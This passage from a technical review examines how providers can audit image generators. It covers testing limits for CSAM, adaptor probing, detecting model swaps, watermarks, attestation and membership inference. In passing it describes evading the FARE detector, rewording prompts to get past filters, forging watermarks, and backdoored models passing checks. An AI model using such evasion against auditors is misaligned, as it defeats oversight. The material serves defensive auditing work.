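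Creţu and colleagues explain that neither theory nor testing can currently prove that a model lacks a capability. They propose measuring how long a particular attack takes. If each attempt succeeds with probability r, an attacker who wants to succeed with probability α needs the smallest n for which

1 − (1 − r)^n ≥ α

The total time is any time spent adapting the model plus n times the time needed to make and check one image. A developer could call a model secure against that attack if the total exceeds some long period, such as 20 years.

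At ten seconds per attempt, an attacker could make about 63 million attempts in 20 years. To keep the attacker's overall chance of success below 95%, the chance of success per attempt, r, would have to be under about one in 21 million. To show this by random sampling at 95% confidence, a tester would need the same 63 million attempts without a success, because the zero-failure bound uses the same formula. The result would still apply only to prompts chosen in the same way.

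### When the test itself is illegal

A provider can't test whether a model can generate CSAM by sending prompts and counting failures. Suriyakumar and colleagues point out that attempting to generate it is unlawful in several jurisdictions, including the United States, regardless of the tester's intent or whether the attempt succeeds.

In *Position* (July 2026), Kale, Portnoff and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and the child-safety organisation Thorn set out who may do what, from a mainly American perspective.

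| | Access CSAM | Train a model on it | Generate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| General public | No | No | No |
| AI developers and providers | Only in limited cases | Only in limited cases | No |
| Reporting hotlines | Yes | Yes | No |
| Law enforcement | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only law enforcement is allowed to generate the material to find out what a model can do, and it may lack the budget or technical expertise. Developers report that they either test substitute concepts or avoid this kind of testing. Kale and colleagues consider the restrictions ethical and necessary, but argue that they make many standard safety methods unusable.

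Kale and colleagues list 15 open problems, including how to stop a model from combining concepts that are harmless on their own. In one experiment, they trained models on separate pictures of blonde people and people wearing glasses. The models could then generate blonde people wearing glasses, a combination that was not in the training data. A supplier's assurance that its training data contained no CSAM is therefore weak evidence that the model can't produce it. Kale and colleagues ask policymakers to let vetted institutions test models for this capability in a secure setting.

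In a November paper, Mai and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and MIT examine laws on CSAM and non-consensual intimate images of adults, and consider what technical evidence would help to apply them. One difficulty is that many laws depend on intent. England and Wales ban image generators made with the intention of producing CSAM, and Texas bans AI systems whose sole purpose is to produce it. Evidence that a general-purpose model can make an illegal image doesn't establish that intention or sole purpose. A Minnesota law instead concerns what a service does. It prohibits those who control a service from letting users "nudify" pictures of identifiable people, with an exception for tools that require substantial skill from the user. A provider in Minnesota therefore has more reason to care about what its model can do.

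A capability may also depend on several models used together. A general editing tool and a small add-on trained on one person's face might each be harmless alone but together produce intimate images of that person. Mai and colleagues also warn that nobody yet knows when results on substitute concepts carry over to real abuse material, which models may represent differently.

The UK has gone furthest towards lawful testing. Section 111 of its Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets the government authorise approved organisations to test whether an AI system can produce CSAM or non-consensual intimate images. Mai and colleagues report that the legal defence for such testing is not yet operational, so a UK provider can't rely on it. Once it is operational, a provider would presumably need authorisation or an authorised tester.

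The United States has no comparable exemption at federal or state level. Proposals for a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for good-faith testers, have circulated for some time. In a 2024 position paper, Longpre and others asked AI companies to promise not to sue or ban such researchers. Such promises would help with many kinds of testing, but a company can't waive criminal law, so research on CSAM would need action from legislators or prosecutors.

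### Examining a model without making a picture

Suriyakumar and colleagues developed Gaussian probing to test whether someone trained a LoRA adaptor on a particular kind of harmful content. LoRA adaptors are small add-on files that people train and share to specialise a larger image model. The method examines the adaptor without generating anything.

1. The auditor adds the adaptor to its base model and gives the model pure random noise, without a prompt.
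2. The model runs its denoising steps while the auditor records activations from chosen layers. The auditor never converts the result into a picture.
3. The auditor averages the activations over the steps and over many samples of noise, which gives one list of numbers for the adaptor.
4. A simple classifier, trained on adaptors of known types, labels the list.

To test the idea, Suriyakumar and colleagues trained 1,000 adaptors on ordinary images and 1,000 on adult pornography. They varied the training settings at random so that the classifier couldn't use them as clues. They evaluated the method on three base models, Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL 1.0 and FLUX.1-dev, which range from 860 million to 12 billion parameters. On all three, the classifier separated the two groups almost perfectly in standard tests. The researchers regard this result as an upper bound on its accuracy because they had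 controlled so many of the conditions.

The researchers then collected about 1,000 SDXL adaptors from CivitAI. Gaussian probing had an AUROC of 0.924, meaning a randomly chosen pornographic adaptor would score higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one 92.4% of the time. A simpler classifier that used the raw weights did about equally well, at 0.920, but it relied partly on the size of the weights. When the researchers rescaled the weights to remove this clue, its AUROC fell to 0.832, while Gaussian probing's was 0.943.

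In the test on CSAM, the adaptors stayed under the control of authorised organisations, and the researchers never had them. The method detected every adaptor, but the test included only a few. The last column below gives the lowest true sensitivity compatible with a perfect result at 95% confidence, assuming the adaptors were a random sample.

| Base model | CSAM adaptors | Caught | Sensitivity could be as low as |
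|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 18 | 85% |
| SDXL 1.0 | 34 | 34 | 92% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 74 | 96% |

The method wrongly labelled fewer than 1% of ordinary adaptors as CSAM for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. The rate was highest, at 4.21%, for FLUX.1-dev, where computing and security constraints limited the researchers to four noise samples per adaptor. The method also flagged a few per cent of the adult adaptors, some of which may have involved CSAM.

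These are good results, but a hosting platform would still have to deal with false alarms. Suppose people upload 100,000 adaptors and 100 of them specialise in CSAM. With perfect sensitivity and a false positive rate of 1%, about one alarm in 11 would be real. At 4.21%, it would be about one in 43. Normally the platform would then look at what each flagged model produces, but it may not lawfully do so. It would instead have to rely on other evidence, such as the adaptor's description, or refer the case to the authorities.

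Gaussian probing also needs the weights of both the adaptor and the base model, so a provider that only calls an API can't use it. A platform that hosts models or a supplier that accepts customers' adaptors could use it, but would learn only whether an adaptor specialises in the harmful content. The capability might instead come from the base model or from a combination of adaptors, and Suriyakumar and colleagues leave open whether a similar method could work on a base model alone.

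### Checking for a particular concept

*What Lurks Within?*, by Yuan and colleagues, addresses a more specific question, such as whether a fine-tuned model can draw a particular celebrity or cartoon character. The auditor adds noise to a few pictures of the target and has both the fine-tuned model and its base model predict that noise. If the model learned the concept during fine-tuning, its predictions should improve on the base model's by more for these pictures than for unrelated ones. To judge whether the difference is large enough, the auditor uses an outlier detector fitted only to the results for unrelated pictures.

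Prompts have the most influence early in denoising, so for those steps the method keeps the base model's settings in the layers that connect words to the picture. This means the auditor doesn't need to know which word activates the concept.

Yuan and colleagues tested this on 320 models that they had fine-tuned themselves and 690 that people had shared on CivitAI. In the main comparisons on their own models, accuracy was 92% for both celebrities and cartoon characters. Six methods that generated pictures and checked them for the target were between 44% and 79% accurate. One of these took its prompts from automatic captions of the target pictures and checked the results with an image classifier. It recognised the celebrity in only 6% of the cases where the model had learned to draw one. An audit based on ordinary-looking prompts can therefore miss a capability almost every time, even when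 the auditor knows whom to look for.

The method generates no finished pictures, but it needs existing pictures of the target. An auditor could use it to look for a celebrity's face or a company's logo. For CSAM, holding the reference pictures would usually be illegal, so Suriyakumar and colleagues start from random noise. Gaussian probing needs labelled examples of harmful adaptors instead, and authorised organisations may be able to supply results on those adaptors without handing over the adaptors themselves.

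### What the EU ban asks of safeguards

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned certain AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or CSAM, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The first part of the ban covers realistic images, video and audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

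The amending regulation's recitals explain the law but don't bind on their own. According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, the ban applies to a company that places a system on the market if it intends the system to produce the banned material, or if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A company that offers an image service under its own name is probably responsible under these rules even if another company built the model.

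The law doesn't require a model to be incapable of making the images. Recital 12 states that the ban shouldn't prevent companies from developing the technical capability, and its examples of safeguards include prompt guardrails and output controls as well as data cleaning and refusal training. Blocking the images can therefore be enough if it works well. Adequate safeguards must match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the banned material. They must also account for foreseeable workarounds that need no "significant technical modification".

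Testing outputs can provide much of this evidence. For images of adults, a provider could recruit testers who explicitly agree to the attempts, send several thousand requests to undress their photos, and report an upper bound on the failure rate. It could also repeat requests to see whether failures are reproducible, and have attackers reword prompts to try to get around the filters. The recital doesn't settle whether fine-tuning counts as a significant technical modification, and it doesn't give an acceptable failure rate. The Commission's draft guidelines may help. They are open for consultation until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

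Output tests can't cover everything the recital mentions. A provider needs a comparison with other companies' safeguards to show that its own match the state of the art, and records to show that it corrected misuse that users reported. Pictures can't prove consent either, and under the recital, services intended for intimate images should collect it reliably and be able to demonstrate it.

Providers usually cannot directly test whether a model outputs CSAM. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the CSAM part of the ban is subject to a "without right" defence under national law. This defence might protect some authorised testing, but a provider would need to check in each country.

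A provider can still lawfully obtain some useful evidence. Kale and colleagues write that hotlines can give organisations that build detection technology secure, limited access to real CSAM. With a hotline's help, a provider could measure how much of that material its output detector misses, without anyone generating new images. If the detector performs as well on the generator's images as on the hotline's, the chance that a single request releases CSAM is no higher than that miss rate.

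## Whether the served model is the one tested, and what it was trained on

A safety test covers a service as it ran on the day it was tested. The model supplier can later replace the weights, compress them to save memory, run fewer denoising steps or loosen a filter. The provider may not notice, because the API still accepts the same requests and returns pictures that look much the same.

Suppose 3,000 tests with no failures support an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate, and the supplier then sends 5% of requests to a cheaper model without telling the provider. Nobody has tested that model, so as far as the provider knows, it could fail on every request, and the upper bound for the whole service rises to about 5.1%. The true rate is probably far lower, but the provider can't establish that from the earlier tests.

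Suppliers have a financial reason to make such changes. For example, *FARE* (Yao and Juarez, 2026) found that cutting a generator from 20 denoising steps to 10 reduced the time per image by 46.5% and the estimated energy by 42.3%. Substitution may already be fairly common among companies that resell access to language models. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) audited resellers with obscure factual questions that the advertised model answers consistently, though sometimes wrongly. Seven of 28 resold models gave answers statistically inconsistent with the official version's, and most of the seven were sold as expensive proprietary models. A mismatch doesn't prove that the model was swapped. Still, a provider that gets its image generator through a reseller has the same reason to check which model it is being served.

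### How FARE recognises a certified generator

FARE, short for Forensic Acceptance Region Estimation, checks whether a single image is consistent with a generator that an auditor approved earlier. It uses the faint traces that a generator leaves in its pictures, and needs no access to the weights. An agreement between the auditor and the supplier fixes the model and its settings, and the procedure then runs as follows:

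1. **Enrolment.** The supplier runs the approved model, and the auditor collects 100,000 images to train a small neural network and another 10,000 to set a threshold.
2. **Patches.** The auditor's program cuts each image into squares of 32 by 32 pixels, so a picture of 512 by 512 pixels gives 256 patches. The network's first layer predicts each pixel from its neighbours and subtracts the real value. This removes most of the scene and leaves the fine texture.
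3. **Training.** The network learns to give low scores to patches from the approved model. Because the auditor has no images from other generators, the training program makes counterexamples from the approved ones. It blurs, compresses, crops or adds noise to some images, and alters some patches slightly in whatever way the network finds hardest to detect. The network learns to give all of these high scores.
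4. **Image score.** The score of an image is the average of its ten highest patch scores, since the traces of a different generator may show in only a few places.
5. **Threshold.** The auditor scores the 10,000 held-out images and sets the threshold at about the 100th highest score, so that roughly 1% of approved images score above it.
6. **Verification.** The auditor scores one new image from the running service in the same way and flags it if the score is above the threshold.

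A false positive here is an image that does come from the approved model but gets flagged anyway. Yao and Juarez measured how many images FARE caught after various changes, with the false positive rate set at 1%:

| Change after enrolment | Images detected |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion replaced by other generators, mostly diffusion models | 99.45% |
| One version of Stable Diffusion replaced by another, average | 92.56% |
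| Stable Diffusion 1.4 replaced by 1.5, the hardest pair | 85.85% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 with weights compressed to 4 bits | 98.27% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 with weights compressed to 6 bits | 86.42% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 with denoising steps cut from 20 to 5 | 98.29% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 with denoising steps cut from 20 to 10 | 80.86% |

None of the six older methods in the comparison detected more than 19% of the images in either of the first two rows. Much of the improvement comes from the counterexamples. Without them, FARE's detection rate in the first row fell to 0.97%.

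The mildest changes are the hardest to detect and the easiest for a supplier to make without customers complaining. They can still affect safety. As noted earlier, standard image models produced more unsafe content when run with only 16 steps, which suggests that cutting the steps from 20 to 10 changes more than picture quality.

### From one image to a whole service

At a 1% false positive rate, an auditor who checked every image from a service that makes 10 million a day would get about 100,000 false alarms a day. Lowering the rate to 0.1% cuts FARE's detection of swaps between Stable Diffusion versions to 62.39% when it scores only one image. Averaging the scores of five images raises detection to 98.27%, because the small shifts caused by the wrong version add up while chance differences between images tend to cancel out.

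However, all five images must come from the substitute, so a supplier that replaces only some of its output would weaken the signal. Yao and Juarez also haven't shown that batches help as much with compression or reduced steps. The low false positive rate is also uncertain, because with 10,000 held-out images, a threshold meant to give 0.1% could give from about 0.05% to 0.17%.

To detect partial substitution, a provider could instead count flags in a random sample, using the 1% threshold. FARE would flag about 10 of 1,000 images from the approved model. If the supplier had sent 5% of requests to another version of Stable Diffusion, FARE would flag about 56, far too many to be chance.

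If FARE flags only 10, the provider can conclude with 95% confidence that less than about 0.8% of images came from a substitute, provided that FARE detects the substitute as reliably as it detected the other versions. Even then, the bound on failures is about 0.9% rather than the original 0.1%, because in the worst case every substituted image is harmful.

### What FARE assumes

Yao and Juarez assume that the supplier is honest during enrolment. A supplier that enrolled its cheap model would pass every later check. The provider can reduce this risk by enrolling the generator on images from the same period as its safety tests, perhaps taken from its own logs, so that FARE tests for the model that passed them. Enrolment takes more images than most safety tests produce. For Stable Diffusion versions, 10,000 training images worked nearly as well as 100,000, but a few thousand did noticeably worse.

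The agreement in these experiments allows no changes. If the supplier starts compressing its pictures differently or resizing them, FARE should flag a violation, even if the generator is the same. Yao and Juarez suggest that an agreement could permit expected changes, but they have not tested one that does. Until someone tests such an agreement, a provider should expect some alarms with innocent causes.

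All the generators in the tests had openly available weights. Yao and Juarez did not test a commercial API, because such a service may change its model without giving a version label that outsiders can verify, and the researchers could not then know which images to count as swaps. FARE still worked when the prompts covered different subjects from those at enrolment, but it was not tested on diagrams or text-heavy pictures, which are the formats of many of the forged certificates and notices in FVH-Bench.

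A supplier could also try to disguise its images. In one experiment, attackers who knew everything about FARE altered images that it had detected. FARE then accepted 0.67% of them when the changes had to be hard to see, and 77.64% when they didn't. A supplier that wants to keep its customers would presumably avoid visible damage, but it could try attacks other than the two kinds tested, such as training the cheap model to imitate the approved one.

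FARE would probably miss a change to a filter that only blocks images. If the supplier loosens its output detector, harmful images reach users more often, but they still come from the approved generator and carry its usual traces. A provider could detect the change by regularly resending a fixed set of prompts that the service used to refuse and counting how many now succeed.

When FARE finds a change, it doesn't show whether the service has become safer or more dangerous. The flags could look the same whether the supplier switched to a worse model to save money or to a better one to fix a known failure, so the provider has to repeat its safety tests either way.

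### What a watermark shows about origin

An invisible watermark might offer an easier check. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the system Google uses to mark its AI-generated pictures. At the time of writing, the system had marked more than ten billion images and video frames. One neural network, the encoder, makes small changes to a finished picture, and another, the decoder, looks for them. The mark can also carry a payload, a short hidden message that may identify a customer or a model. A version for outside partners can store 136 bits in a 512-by-512-pixel picture.

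The watermark detector has to decide whether a score is high enough to count. Gowal and colleagues compare it with the scores of n pictures known to carry no mark and compute

p = (1 + number of unmarked pictures that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

If none of 9,999 unmarked pictures scores as high as the tested picture, p is 0.0001. If the unmarked pictures are representative, declaring a mark only when p is at or below a chosen limit keeps the false positive rate at or below that limit.

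A low p is good evidence that the picture carries the mark. It shows that someone ran the picture through the encoder or forged the mark, but not which model generated it. Gowal and colleagues designed the encoder to work on the output of any generator, so that one system could mark pictures from all of Google's current and future models. As Yao and Juarez point out, a supplier that controls the encoder or its key can therefore put the approved model's watermark on pictures from another model. Building the watermark into the generation process wouldn't solve this, because the supplier could build the same mark into the substitute model.

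Competing suppliers now mark their images with the same technology, SynthID. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announced that the company would add it to images from ChatGPT and its API. OpenAI's public checking tool looks for signals that a file "was processed by OpenAI tools", so a positive result points to the company but not to a model version. If the tool finds no signal, OpenAI draws no conclusion, since edits can remove the mark. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* similarly describes checks for whether Google's AI created or altered a picture.

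A supplier could write the exact model version into a watermark's payload, or into signed metadata attached to the file. That would help an honest supplier keep track of its versions. But *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a paper on verifying language-model services, points out that any signed receipt is "a statement by the party whose cheating we want to detect". A watermark is more useful to a provider for finding out whether a harmful picture circulating online came from its own service.

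### Attestation by secure hardware

Stronger evidence would let the provider check which program ran without relying on the supplier's word. Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the machine's owner can't secretly alter. The chip measures the program as it starts and signs the measurement with a key from the manufacturer. If the program also checks the weights, the number of denoising steps and the filters against a published digest, a short cryptographic summary, the signature covers those too. A provider that runs its safety tests on this service can later confirm that the digest hasn't changed since the tests.

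This would reveal some changes that FARE misses, such as a looser output filter. It also seems quick to check. In *EnclaveX* (2026), verifying a protected system with an Intel processor and an Nvidia H200 graphics chip took about 1.2 seconds, and a service would presumably do this once per session, not for every picture. That time doesn't include the slowdown from running an image generator in protected mode.

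The bigger obstacle is that suppliers rarely offer protected computing for AI models. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems in use, found in September that Google and Amazon sold it as a general service but not through their main AI model services, Vertex AI and Bedrock. OpenAI and Anthropic documented no such option. The survey nevertheless rates the technology as near-term and estimates that suppliers could comply with a legal requirement within two to three years.

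According to *FlashProve-Next*, attestation also moves the provider's trust to the chip manufacturer's keys and firmware, and to the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from signals such as timing or power use. The method works only on certain graphics chips, not on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium, which many large services use.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust the manufacturer. The supplier first publishes a commitment to its weights, which fixes them without revealing them. For each picture, it then produces a mathematical proof that the committed model generated it from the given input. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. These proofs check the computation behind a single output, unlike the interactive proofs described earlier, which check a supplier's claim about a failure rate.

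The main problem is the amount of computation a proof needs, which is especially large for image generators because they run a large network many times per picture. In 2024, *opp/ai* extrapolated from small parts of Stable Diffusion's U-Net, the network that predicts the noise, and estimated that a proof for the complete U-Net would take more than four years and about 17,775 terabytes of memory. Proof systems have improved a great deal since. *FlashProve-Next* reports that the most efficient system for language models needs 71 to 93 times as long as the model takes to read its prompt. Newer estimates for a whole image generator are hard to find, so the amount of computation now needed is uncertain, but it is almost certainly too much for routine use.

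Researchers have tried to save work by proving only part of the computation. *opp/ai* proposes proofs only for the layers that contain a fine-tuned add-on. For the rest, it uses a method that needs less computation and accepts results unless someone challenges them. *ZK-WAGON* (2025) proves selected layers of an image generator and ties the proof to the picture with a perceptual hash, a code designed to stay the same when a picture changes slightly. A supplier could in principle change the layers outside the proof. The hash also ties the proof to the picture only loosely, because pictures that differ in small details may share a hash.

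Even a complete proof usually concerns a slightly different model from the one that runs, because most proof systems work with whole numbers and generators use rounded decimals. The two versions' results can diverge over a long computation, and *FlashProve-Next* warns that an honest supplier may then be unable to produce a valid proof for what it served. A similar problem would arise for an image generator if small rounding differences accumulated over its denoising steps.

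A proof also doesn't show how the supplier chose the starting noise. As in the fairness audits described earlier, the auditor should choose the random seeds, so that the supplier can't generate many pictures and submit only the most harmless ones.

Attestation or a zero-knowledge proof would keep a good test result valid for longer, because either can confirm that the service is still running the tested model. Neither shows that the model is safe, since a model that already contained a backdoor when it was tested would pass the same check.

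### How black-box tests look for training data

Suppliers also make claims about their training data, for example that it excludes a photographer's work or pictures from a private website. A *membership inference* test tries to determine whether a particular picture was in the training data. *GenAI Confessions* (Bohacek and Farid, 2025) presents one that only requires uploading a picture and asking for variations.

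Many generators let the user control how far the result may depart from an uploaded picture. Bohacek and Farid use this to test whether a picture was in the training data. They upload the picture with a caption, generate ten images at each of six strengths of this setting, and measure how different each one looks from the original. A simple classifier then decides based on the smallest difference at each strength. The idea is that the results tend to stay close to the uploaded picture if the generator was trained on it, even when the setting allows larger changes.

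In the first experiment, they took photographs around San Francisco in matched pairs and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on one picture from each of 100 pairs. The test was 85% accurate. With the false positive rate set at 1%, it caught 74% of the pictures used in training. In the second, they used 74 pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.4 was already known to have memorised. Accuracy rose to 93%, and the share of training pictures caught at the same false positive rate rose to 90%. They saw the same pattern with ten pictures that the commercial service Midjourney appears to have memorised, but couldn't run the classifier because Midjourney's strength setting works differently.

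These experiments were easier than a real audit. Fine-tuning on only 100 pictures exposes a model to each one far more intensively than training on billions does, and memorised pictures are a small and extreme group. In the second experiment, the comparison pictures came from another image generator, DALL-E 2, so the classifier may have partly separated real pictures from generated ones. There were also only 74 comparison pictures, and even zero false positives among them would be compatible with a true rate of 4%.

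*Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests the harder case of pictures from a model's original training data. Its method, SD-MIA, changes only the picture's caption. A language model rewrites the caption with different wording, a different style or slightly different content, and the generator produces ten images for each version. If the images stay close to the original picture, the method counts this as a sign that the generator learned that picture together with its caption.

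SD-MIA beat seven older methods, but it was still weak on single pictures. On Stable Diffusion 1.4 its AUROC was 0.66, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Six of the seven older methods, including some that use the model's internals, scored between 0.49 and 0.56. At a 5% false positive rate, SD-MIA caught 15.8% of the training pictures. At that rate, about 76% of its positive results would be correct if half of the tested pictures were in the training data, but only about 3% would be if one in 100 were.

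Combining many pictures works much better. With sets of 30, the AUROC rose above 0.95, so a photographer with a large portfolio could learn more than someone with a single picture. SD-MIA also outperformed an older black-box method on the commercial models DALL-E 3, Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o.

### Why a positive score is not proof

An auditor can treat a positive score as proof that a picture was in the training data only if they know how often the test would give a positive score had the supplier left that picture out. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that outsiders can't measure this rate, because they would have to retrain the model, probably many times, on the same data without the picture. Outsiders don't know the data or the training procedure, and training even one large model is extremely expensive.

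Researchers usually measure false positives on other pictures that can't have been in the training data, such as recent ones. Qi and colleagues did this for the commercial models with photographs published since the start of 2025. But newer pictures may differ from older ones in subject or style, and the test may respond to those differences. Qi and colleagues filtered their photographs to make the two groups more alike, which reduces this problem.

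A second problem remains even if the groups match perfectly. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a model trained without a certain item still gives it a suspicious score in half of training runs, by chance, but never gives one to any other unseen item. A test on the other items would show a false positive rate of 0%, while the true rate for the disputed item is 50%. The auditor has only one trained model, so can't tell whether this has happened.

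Similar pictures cause false positives too. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that membership inference tests often misclassify close neighbours of training items as training items. A generator trained on one photographer's picture of a celebrity at a premiere might therefore give a positive score for another photographer's picture from the same evening. That score would be fair evidence that the model had learned something about the scene, but not that the supplier had trained it on the second picture.

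Negative scores are even weaker evidence. A test that detects 15.8% of training pictures misses the other 84.2%, so a provider can't use a negative score to confirm that the supplier left a picture out of the training data.

### Stronger evidence about training data

Zhang and colleagues describe three kinds of evidence that avoid the problem. One is to plant a random *canary* before the supplier collects its data. Suppose a photographer makes 1,000 versions of a picture, each with a different faint pattern, publishes one at random and keeps the other 999 private. Later, a test ranks all 1,000 by how familiar they seem to the model. If the model never learned from the published version, that version is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, so the chance that it ranks among the top k is at most

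k / 1,000

and the chance that it ranks first is at most 0.1%. Nobody has to retrain the model to know this, because the randomness comes from the photographer's choice. The method requires planning ahead, though, and the pattern has to survive both training and whatever the supplier does to its data. A related approach puts a watermark on a whole collection before publication and later tests whether the model has picked it up.

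The third kind of evidence is extraction, which means getting the model to reproduce a large and distinctive part of a picture. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model would almost never do this by chance. The models in Bohacek and Farid's experiments could produce near-copies of the pictures they had memorised. For a provider with only prompts and outputs, a near-copy is the most convincing sign that a picture was in the training data. Models never reproduce most of their training pictures this closely, so failing to extract a picture is only weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on it.

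Verifying that the training data excluded something requires the supplier's help. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes proof systems in which a trainer commits to its data and weights and then proves that it carried out each training step on them. According to the paper, the fine-tuning of small add-ons is the natural place to start, because the large base model stays fixed. An auditor would still have to search the committed data for the excluded material. If the supplier proved only the fine-tuning, the proof also would not show what the base model had learned before.
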